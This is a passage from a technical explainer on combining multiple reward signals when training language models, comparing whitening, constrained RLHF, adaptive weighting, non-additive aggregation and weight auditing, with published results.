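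Another of their tests supports the same conclusion. They weakened the whitening by using a statistical technique called shrinkage to pull the estimated correlations towards zero, which lowered the highest estimate from 0.87 to 0.37. If whitening had caused the loss, weakening it should have helped, but the average training reward was 0.968, compared with 0.970 for ordinary WAS-PO.

They did not run the control with three or four rewards, where WAS-PO got higher rewards than GDPO. Batch normalisation might explain those gains too. Unlike GDPO, it does not magnify tiny differences in length, and it gives a training signal even when all four responses to a prompt score the same.

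Estimation error is also a problem, because each batch has only 32 responses. WAS-PO smooths its correlation estimates over time by giving each new batch a weight of 1%. But with three rewards, the theoretical upper bound on the squared error in the weights at step 100 is 7.3, while the squared size of the correction is 0.25. The bound is loose, so the true error may be far smaller, but the theory doesn't rule out an error larger than the correction.

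The estimates also pool responses to different prompts. In the earlier example of an easy and a hard prompt, two scores had a pooled correlation of 0.8 but moved in opposite directions within each prompt. With declared weights of 1 and 0.3, whitening by the pooled correlation changes the lighter reward's weight to −0.30. Whitening by a negative within-prompt correlation would instead raise that weight, for example to 0.63 if the correlation were −0.5.

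### A format reward that fell

The reversal was harmful when Olaleye and colleagues trained the same model on school mathematics. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, plus 0.3 if it was in the requested format. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Step | WAS-PO: correct | WAS-PO: correct and formatted | GDPO: correct | GDPO: correct and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67.5% | 66.6% | 69.1% | 67.5% |
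| 50 | 69.7% | 27.7% | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| 500 | 80.6% | 13.2% | 86.3% | 86.3% |

At step 10, almost every correct answer was also well formatted, so the correlation was about 0.98. Dividing the weights of 2.94 and −2.01 by the standard deviations of the two rewards gives raw-reward weights of about 6.3 for correctness and −4.3 for format. A correct, formatted answer therefore scored 2.0 higher than a wrong, unformatted one, and a correct but unformatted answer scored 6.3 higher. Under the declared weights, these differences would have been 1.3 and 1.

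Format may not fall despite its negative weight, because favouring correct answers also favours formatted ones. If we hold these raw-reward weights fixed and calculate the best policy starting from the step-10 mix of answers, the share of answers that are both correct and formatted rises from 67% to 77% with a KL penalty coefficient of β = 2, but falls to 49% with β = 1 and 1% with β = 0.5. Olaleye and colleagues used no KL penalty, so nothing kept the model at the stage where both scores improve.

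As formatted answers disappeared, the correlation fell to about 0.41 by step 50. But WAS-PO's smoothed estimate of the correlation changes slowly and could not drop below the threshold of 0.55 before about step 58, which was too late to prevent the loss of formatted answers. If the correlation stayed low, the weight on format should have turned positive later in training, yet the format score was still only 0.13 at the end.

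In the tool-calling runs with three and four rewards, the estimated correlation between format and length also sometimes reached 1.000, but no run collapsed. Olaleye and colleagues attribute this to how much the model could change the reversed reward. Among tool-calling responses that pass the gate, the length score hardly varies. In the mathematics runs, the model could drop the format without reducing correctness, because the grader accepted the last number in the response.

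The risk would be more serious if the reward with the smaller weight measured safety. Olaleye and colleagues advise against whitening a safety reward unless the developer constrains its raw-reward weight to be non-negative. More generally, they suggest, but have not tested, setting negative weights to zero or switching whitening off when a reward with a negative weight keeps falling.

### Whitening with equal weights

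*Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* whitens rewards and adds them with equal weights, which avoids reversals when there are two rewards. But with equal weights and equal variances, the formulas above give both rewards the same new weight, a/√(1 + ρ), so whitening leaves their ratio unchanged. Three of the four tasks in the paper's training mix have only two rewards, so on those tasks whitening mainly changes the size of the updates.

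The paper tested whitening alone on a small model. Compared with GDPO, whitening raised the score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, from 78.6 to 81.3, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 58.5% to 60.3%. The other five scores changed by at most about 1.2 points. Both of the larger gains were on the kinds of task that had two rewards, so a correction of the relative weights is unlikely to explain them. The paper also tested the full method, which includes a new normalisation step, on the much larger LongCat-Flash model, but compared it only with GRPO.

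With more than two rewards, whitening changes the ratios. For three rewards correlated like the dean's scores, equal weights become 1 : 0.77 : 0.77, and the predicted gains change from 1 : 1.7 : 1.7 to 1 : 1.3 : 1.3. Fully inverting the correlation matrix would make the gains equal.

A stronger case for whitening arises when the scores are several noisy measurements of one thing. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, have a language model write criteria for judging a response, remove redundant ones, and weight the rest. Let μ_k be how strongly criterion k tends to favour the better of two responses, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the criteria's errors. Their limit on the chance of choosing the wrong response is lowest when the weights maximise

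$$\frac{(w^\top\mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma w},$$

and the solution is proportional to Σ⁻¹μ. Estimating μ requires human preference labels, which they don't have. They assume instead that no direction is more informative than another after whitening, which leads to the weights Σ^{-1/2}**1**, where **1** is a vector of ones.

| Weights on the criteria | JudgeBench, GPT-4o as judge | Human preferences, GPT-4o as judge |
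|---|---|---|
| Equal | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| Chosen by a language model | 72.4% | 72.6% |
| Whitened | 73.3% | 73.7% |

Whitened weights also gave the highest accuracy when Llama 3.1 405B was the judge. The JudgeBench comparison has only 350 pairs of responses, so the differences in accuracy amount to a few pairs each, but the human preference set has about 10,200 pairs.

These weights are used to predict which response people prefer, not to express anyone's priorities, so a better prediction is a good reason to change them. Even so, estimates of Σ from unlabelled scores can't show whether two criteria agree because they make the same errors or because both are accurate, so accurate criteria may lose weight too. *MatrixReward* (2026) gives less weight to a criterion that is highly correlated with others, then combines the result with a separate weight for the criterion's importance to the request.

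### Removing verbosity from a reward model

Developers can also remove a correlation inside the reward model, before training a policy. ArmoRM, the 2024 reward model from Wang, Xiong and colleagues, uses a small network to choose how much weight each head gets for a given prompt. These weights can't be negative, so if most heads favour wordy answers, no choice of weights can cancel the bias. This is why they subtract a verbosity term from each head:

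$$r_k' = r_k - \lambda_k\, r_{\text{verbosity}}.$$

They choose λ_k so that the adjusted score has zero rank correlation with verbosity on the UltraFeedback data. If they used ordinary correlation instead, λ_k would be the slope from a regression of the head on verbosity. In that case, if standardised helpfulness and correctness scores each have a weight of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.5 with a standardised verbosity score, the adjusted total gives verbosity a weight of −0.5.

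In this case the negative weight is deliberate, because the developer has decided that length has no value in itself and wants the weights to apply to the part of the other rewards that verbosity can't predict. Unlike ZCA whitening, which treats all the rewards alike, this method singles out one and leaves the correlations among the others largely in place. But if thorough answers are both longer and better, the adjustment removes some of the credit they deserve.

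Later methods build the separation into the reward model:

- ODIN (2024) splits the reward into a quality signal and a length signal and discards the second before training the policy, as *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes.
- *CoLD* (2025) scores individual steps of mathematical reasoning and trains a second module to absorb the effect of length.
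- *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reduces how much the model's internal representation reveals about which response is longer.
- *BiasReducer* (2026) edits a finished reward model and decides for each new dataset which dependences to reduce.

Removing a correlation on one set of responses may not remove it on another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, re-tested a published length correction on five reward models. On a set of general instructions, it cut the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But within prompts, the correlation became negative for the four strongest reward models, and for three of them it was larger in size than before the correction. A policy trained on such a reward would learn to write shorter answers, even though the pooled correlation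 is close to zero.

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports that correcting a reward for length reversed the effect of training on response length. The reward came from a critic, a network that scores responses. Training shortened responses by 35% without the correction and lengthened them by 34% with the full correction, until they reached the token limit.

Penalizing one attribute can also change a different one. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a learned reward minus a penalty for each token, with four runs at each of three penalty levels. Between no penalty and the highest one, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy both stayed at the original model's level. The covariance rule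 would predict this if shorter answers tend to hedge less, because raising the weight on brevity also raises whatever has a positive covariance with it.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can rule out this kind of substitution, even if the tester knows the true reward. They recommend training a policy on the corrected reward, or using it to select the best of many samples, and then measuring other attributes of the output, such as confidence and flattery. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating another.

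### Merging duplicate rewards

When two rewards measure nearly the same thing, Olaleye and colleagues recommend merging them or leaving them unwhitened. Whitening reverses the sign of the smaller weight if the weights are unequal, and only partly corrects the double counting if they are equal. Two nearly identical rewards with a weight of 1 each count as 2 in an ordinary sum of standardised rewards, and as about 1.4 after whitening. With m near-copies weighted 1 each, the total after whitening is about √m. Olaleye and colleagues acknowledge that, by this advice, their own runs with three and four rewards were poor candidates for whitening.

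A developer who merges correlated rewards has to choose a weight for the merged reward. If the original weights were meant as exchange rates, the merged reward should get their sum, which leaves the total reward unchanged when the merged rewards are exact copies. If the developer had counted one concern twice by accident, the merged reward should get only one of the weights. As with the dean's scores, the developer can't tell from the correlation which case applies.

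Researchers who generate criteria with language models disagree about whether repetition among the criteria is a fault. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) treats it as one. The method leaves out criteria at random during training so that the policy can't rely too heavily on any of them, but leaving one out has little effect if another repeats the same requirement. With three copies and a 30% chance of dropping each, the requirement disappears only 2.7% of the time. The method therefore groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together.

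*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) prompts a language model to write criteria from the viewpoints of several roles, and removes only exact duplicates. It argues that when several roles independently raise similar points, their agreement may show that the point is important, and that merging the criteria would lose this information. This argument is weaker when one language model plays every role, because the repetition may reflect the model's habits instead of independent judgement.

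## How else can a developer get the trade-off that is wanted?

A developer can state the outcome they want and let training find the weights. They can also change the weights as the model learns, combine the scores without adding them, or keep a fixed weighted sum but test what it does before relying on it.

### Setting levels instead of weights

In *constrained training*, the developer picks one component to maximise and sets a minimum level, θ_k, for the average of each of the others. The usual method gives each constraint a *multiplier*, μ_k, and looks for

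$$\max_\pi \min_{\mu \ge 0}\; J_0 + \sum_k \mu_k (J_k - \theta_k).$$

At any moment the policy is learning from an ordinary weighted sum, r_0 + μ_1 r_1 + … + μ_K r_K. The multipliers μ_1, …, μ_K are weights that the algorithm adjusts during training. It raises a multiplier while the corresponding component is below its required level and lowers it, though never below zero, while the component is above that level.

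In the earlier example of correctness and friendliness, with jointly normal standardised scores and β = 1, the developer could maximise correctness while requiring friendliness to rise by at least 0.3 standard deviations.

| Correlation | Multiplier on friendliness | Gain in friendliness | Gain in correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

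The developer doesn't need to know the correlation, because the multiplier adjusts to it. But a developer who sets a constraint doesn't know the exchange rate in advance, just as one who sets a weight doesn't know the outcome. In the first row, a slightly stricter requirement would reduce correctness (net of the KL penalty) by 0.8 units for each extra unit of friendliness. The final multiplier is worth checking because it gives this rate, and a developer who finds the loss too large can relax the requirement.

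Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, brought this method to the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers ranked responses separately on the two qualities, and the researchers trained a reward model for helpfulness and a *cost model* for harm, whose score is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones. Training then maximised the average reward while holding the average cost below a limit. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that handle images, gives the rule for the multiplier λ:

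$$\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda + \alpha\, \lambda\, J_C,$$

where J_C is a moving average of the cost relative to its limit and α is a learning rate. The logarithm keeps λ positive.

After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on Dai and colleagues' test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Each round also brought new human data, and the later ones added prompts from people trying to provoke harmful answers, so the drop can't all be attributed to the multiplier. A more direct test compared the multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4, as judge, still preferred the model trained with the multiplier.

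In theory, a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier should do equally well, because the policy that solves the constrained problem also maximises that weighted sum. The advantage may come from the path training takes, or from the grid of fixed weights, which had no values between 2 and 5.

A limit on the average cost also permits rare but severe violations. If 95% of responses have a cost of −1 and 5% have a cost of 10, the average is −0.45, which satisfies a limit of zero. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that address this kind of weakness. HC-RLHF requires the limit to hold with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

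### Where over-optimisation begins

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) uses constraints to keep each component's score from rising past its *proxy point*, the point beyond which a higher score no longer means a better response.

The researchers trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. In place of human ratings, they used an evaluation score that averaged other measures of text quality and diversity. When the model trained on either reward alone, this score rose and then fell. The researchers then fitted a surface that predicted the score from both rewards together. The surface peaked at a different pair of reward values from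 the two peaks they had found separately, and training towards that joint peak gave better results.

Moskovitz and colleagues conclude that correlation between rewards significantly affects where over-optimisation begins. They show that proxy points found for each reward separately can be wrong for a combined reward, but they did not vary the correlation. The joint peak could also move because the quality of a reply depends on the combination of wording and intent. In addition, the peak was predicted from the fitted surface, and no single run reached it.

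Their two best methods kept the policy as close as possible to the original model while requiring each reward to reach either at least its proxy point or exactly that point. Both beat a fixed weighted sum whose weights the researchers had chosen from ten trial runs. Under the "at least" version, the intent score kept rising past its proxy point, which may explain why this version did slightly worse than the "exactly" version. Similarly, in the last row of the table above, a multiplier of zero can't stop friendliness from rising with correctness. An "exactly" constraint can hold friendliness to 0.3 in that row because it allows negative multipliers, but this requires a multiplier of −0.4 and reduces the gain in correctness to 0.72.

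The method depends on good thresholds. Setting them 10% too low or too high made the final model worse, and finding them requires some access to the true evaluation. Moskovitz and colleagues could search for thresholds within one longer run, but they tested only two rewards and acknowledge that the range of workable thresholds was small.

Another weakness is that the standard theory guarantees convergence only for the average of the policies and multipliers over training, so the final policy may still be oscillating around the target. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) aims to guarantee that the final policy itself converges in constrained RLHF with minimum levels on several objectives.

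### Constraints with GRPO

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* expresses each constraint as a rate, such as the share of responses that may break a rule. A rate is easier to choose than a limit on a learned score. On school mathematics problems, the paper's method maximised brevity while requiring correct answers, the right format and whole-number results. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

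| Method | Correct | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 76.8% | 127 |
| Constrained, rewards summed before normalising | 73.1% | 120 |
| Constrained, rewards normalised before summing | 88.7% | 257 |
| Constrained, with PPO instead of GRPO | 89.1% | 328 |

PPO is an older training algorithm that uses a second network to estimate how good a response is likely to be. Two of the three constrained versions avoided trading correctness for brevity, but the version that summed the rewards first did not. When the rewards are summed first, GRPO's divisor depends on the multipliers, so raising one multiplier also changes how much the other components contribute.

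If the components are normalised first, the multipliers no longer apply to raw scores, so the policy doesn't follow the exact gradient of the constrained problem. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation for this reason. The inexact gradient may matter little in practice, since the algorithm keeps raising a multiplier until its component reaches the required level, whatever the units. But the final multiplier then gives a trade-off between standardised scores, and the developer has to convert it to get the trade-off between raw scores.

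The budget paper also uses a separate multiplier for each spending limit that an agent might face, so one trade-off doesn't have to suit every budget. Each multiplier rises when the agent overspends too often at that limit and falls otherwise.

A model trained with a constraint may still not meet it. In the driving experiments in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, the target for staying on the drivable area was 99%. Compliance on real scenes rose from 78.9% before training to 92.8%, which was still below the target.

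### Weights that change during training

Lu and colleagues, in the 2025 paper on dynamic reward weighting, have no target level for each component. Their main method shifts weight towards the objectives that currently have the most influence on learning. At each step they compute the gradient of every objective, g_i, which is the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest. The influence of objective i is the inner product of its gradient with the sum of all the gradients:

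$$I_i = \|g_i\|^2 + \sum_{k \ne i} g_i \cdot g_k.$$

The first term is large when the model still has a lot to learn on the objective. The second is positive when improving this objective also improves the others. The method then multiplies each weight by exp(ηI_i/μ) and rescales the weights to sum to 1. Here η is a learning rate and μ is a constant that damps the changes.

This rule gives more weight to objectives that support each other, while whitening would give them less. Suppose three gradients have length 1, the first is at right angles to the other two, and those two have an inner product of 0.7. The influences are then 1, 1.7 and 1.7. If η/μ is 0.1 and the gradients stay the same, ten steps take the weights from one-third each to 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40.

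Something similar happened when Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. They found that accuracy and clarity pushed the model in similar directions while conciseness acted almost independently, and the weight on conciseness soon dropped to about 0.2. They attribute the drop to conciseness being quick to learn, but its near-independence from the other two rewards may also have contributed.

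The table compares the method with three fixed weightings. Each entry gives accuracy, length in tokens and clarity, averaged over the Pareto-optimal checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from a run. Like GRPO, REINFORCE and RLOO are training algorithms that don't need a second network to estimate a response's value.

| Weights on accuracy, conciseness, clarity | GRPO | REINFORCE | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
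| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.836 / 831 / 0.948 | 0.764 / 1375 / 0.830 | 0.815 / 1100 / 0.905 |
| Equal | 0.830 / 861 / 0.960 | 0.760 / 1336 / 0.850 | 0.820 / 847 / 0.937 |
| 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | 0.835 / 842 / 0.950 | 0.755 / 1361 / 0.825 | 0.830 / 824 / 0.940 |
| Adaptive | 0.836 / 650 / 0.980 | 0.802 / 1202 / 0.868 | 0.820 / 701 / 0.980 |

The adaptive weights gave shorter and clearer answers than fixed weights in every case, but higher accuracy only for REINFORCE. With fixed weights, halving the weight on accuracy changed accuracy by 0.001 under GRPO and raised it under RLOO.

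Their second method gives a rough idea of how much such figures vary by chance. It keeps the developer's weights and multiplies the whole reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the latest checkpoint extends the Pareto front. Every response in a step gets the same factor, so GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation should cancel it. The reported GRPO results with and without the factor still differ by up to 0.018 in accuracy and about 80 tokens in length. If the runs did use that division, these differences are noise. The adaptive method saves at least 180 tokens under GRPO, well above the 80-token difference.

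The adaptive method doesn't use the developer's priorities, so it can't help someone who has a particular trade-off in mind. It also doesn't reliably prevent one objective from declining. In a later study with the same first author, Lu and Jiang tested nine ways of combining objectives, including this one and a constrained method. On two small Qwen2.5 models, every method that learned anything lost at least 10 points of mathematics accuracy from its peak.

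Lu and Jiang propose a different adaptive rule, COVER. It tracks the covariance within each prompt between a component and the advantage the algorithm applies, and raises the component's weight while this covariance is below a target. On one of the Qwen2.5 models, the highest target they tried raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435 and lowered the conciseness score from 0.959 to 0.859. The covariance never reached that target, so the weight on accuracy rose at every step, to 74% of the total. A preset schedule of rising weights might have worked about as well. COVER did not stop news summaries from collapsing to a few words.

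### Combining scores without adding them

A weighted sum lets a surplus on one component make up for any shortfall on another. The rules of Xiong and Singh that favour the worst-off component come from a family of alternatives,

$$R = \Big(\sum_k w_k r_k^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad p \le 1,$$

for positive scores and weights that sum to 1. With p = 1 this is the ordinary sum. Lower values of p give more importance to low scores, down to the minimum rule as p falls towards −∞. Take two responses that score (9, 1) and (4, 4), with equal weights.

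| Rule | Response scoring (9, 1) | Response scoring (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (p = 1) | 5 | 4 |
| Geometric mean (p approaching 0) | 3 | 4 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 1.8 | 4 |
| Minimum | 1 | 4 |

The exchange rate between the components now depends on their scores. For the first response, a small gain on the weaker component raises the geometric mean nine times as much as the same gain on the stronger one. At (4, 4), a small gain on either component raises it by the same amount.

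*Chebyshev scalarisation* applies the minimum rule to shortfalls. The developer chooses an ideal score for each component, multiplies the distance from it by a weight, and minimises the largest weighted shortfall. *A Tale of Two Problems* (Zhang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule because varying the weights can reach the whole Pareto front, including any parts that curve inwards. With weights of 3 on correctness and 1 on style, the best policy's shortfall in correctness is one-third of its shortfall in style, provided that neither can shrink further without the other growing. This ratio holds whatever the correlation, but it depends on the units and the chosen ideals. In Lu and Jiang's tests, a smoothed version of the rule reached a final accuracy of 0.44 on one Qwen2.5 model, compared with 0.42 for COVER, but its responses were three to four times as long.

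A *saturating* reward stops increasing once a score is good enough. Suppose one response scores 4 on correctness and 10 on friendliness, and another scores 6 and 7. With equal weights, the first has the higher total, 14 to 13. If friendliness above 7 adds no reward, the second wins, 13 to 11. A constraint applies to the average across responses, but the cap applies to each one, so a very friendly response can't make up for a rude one elsewhere.

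Multiplying the parts of a reward is more severe, since a zero on any part makes the whole reward zero. This can affect training, as the driving experiments show. The benchmark's score in those experiments multiplies several pass-or-fail safety checks by an average of other qualities.

| Training reward | Score on real scenes | Score on synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None (model before this training) | 0.651 | 0.444 |
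| The benchmark score itself | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| Sum with equal weights | 0.445 | 0.347 |
| Constraints, rewards normalised before summing | 0.774 | 0.516 |

Training on the benchmark score with GRPO made that score worse. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* explains that a single violation removes the entire signal. If every response in a group fails at least one check, they all score zero, so the model gets no credit for breaking one rule instead of three.

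Taking logarithms can preserve more of the signal. *AP-GRPO* (2026), a paper on reconstructing impaired speech, combines a coverage score g with a phonetic score r. With the product gr, an increase in g adds little to the reward when r is low. If r is 0.1, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 0.01. With log g + r, the same increase adds 0.18 whatever the value of r.

### Auditing a weighted sum

Developers of composite indicators sometimes keep the weighted sum but adjust the weights after measuring each part's influence on the total. Kovacic gives the European Skills Index as an example in *Step 5*, a 2021 training course from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. With equal weights, the squared correlations of the index's three parts with the total were 0.64, 0.66 and 0.41. The developers raised the third part's weight to 0.40 and lowered the other two to 0.30 each. Principal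 component analysis would have given the third part a weight of only 0.23, because it gives less weight to parts that correlate poorly with the rest.

A developer can audit a reward in the same way, using the model's predicted gains instead of the ranking. The figures in this example are invented. A developer plans to reward correctness, helpfulness and brevity with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and wants answers to become more correct without becoming longer.

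The developer first uses the reference policy to sample eight responses to each of 300 prompts, then scores them all. Subtracting each prompt's average from its scores leaves only the differences within prompts, and Σ is the covariance matrix of these differences. With this many responses, a correlation near zero has a standard error of roughly 0.02. Suppose the correlations are 0.6 between correctness and helpfulness, −0.2 between correctness and brevity, and −0.4 between helpfulness and brevity. The table shows each component's covariance with the total (Σw), its predicted gain for β = 1, and its straight-line main effect.

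| Component | Weight | Standard deviation | Covariance with total | Predicted gain, in standard deviations | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1 | 0.4 | 0.272 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Helpfulness | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.700 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Brevity | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.036 | −0.18 | 0.05 |

Answers should get longer despite the reward for brevity, assuming the algorithm preserves the declared ratios within a prompt, as GRPO does. If the standard deviations are the same on every prompt, GDPO would in effect apply the weights to standardised scores. The predicted gains would then be in the ratio 1.2 : 0.9 : 0.1, with brevity rising slightly. The developer therefore has to choose the training algorithm before setting the weights.

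Staying with GRPO, the predicted change in brevity is zero when

$$-0.016 - 0.08 \times 0.5 + 0.04\, w = 0,$$

which gives a brevity weight of 1.4. The predicted gain in correctness falls only from 0.68 to 0.64. If the algebra had asked for a negative weight, the developer would have had to change the target, merge or cap a component, or use an "exactly" constraint.

The formula is only a guide, so the developer trains at three weights and measures the results on new prompts.

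| Brevity weight | Predicted change in brevity | Measured change in brevity | Measured gain in correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.18 | −0.30 | 0.50 |
| 1.4 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.47 |
| 2.0 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.38 |

A straight line between the last two rows puts the right weight at about 1.8. The developer trains once more at 1.8, checks qualities that the reward doesn't measure, and re-estimates Σ from the trained model before changing the weights again.

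A constraint that brevity must not fall would automate this search, and the formula predicts that its multiplier would be 1.4. The audit takes more runs, but it shows how much correctness the developer would give up for each level of brevity before choosing one. The audit also needs little new tooling, since a developer could convert the covariances that Lu and Jiang record during training into running estimates of the main effects.

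Some components may not belong in a single sum. Becker and colleagues note that auditors of the Sustainable Society Index advised its developers to present negatively correlated indicators side by side on a scoreboard instead of adding them. A model has to learn from some combination of its rewards, but a developer can report each component's result separately, so that a gain in one doesn't hide a loss in another.
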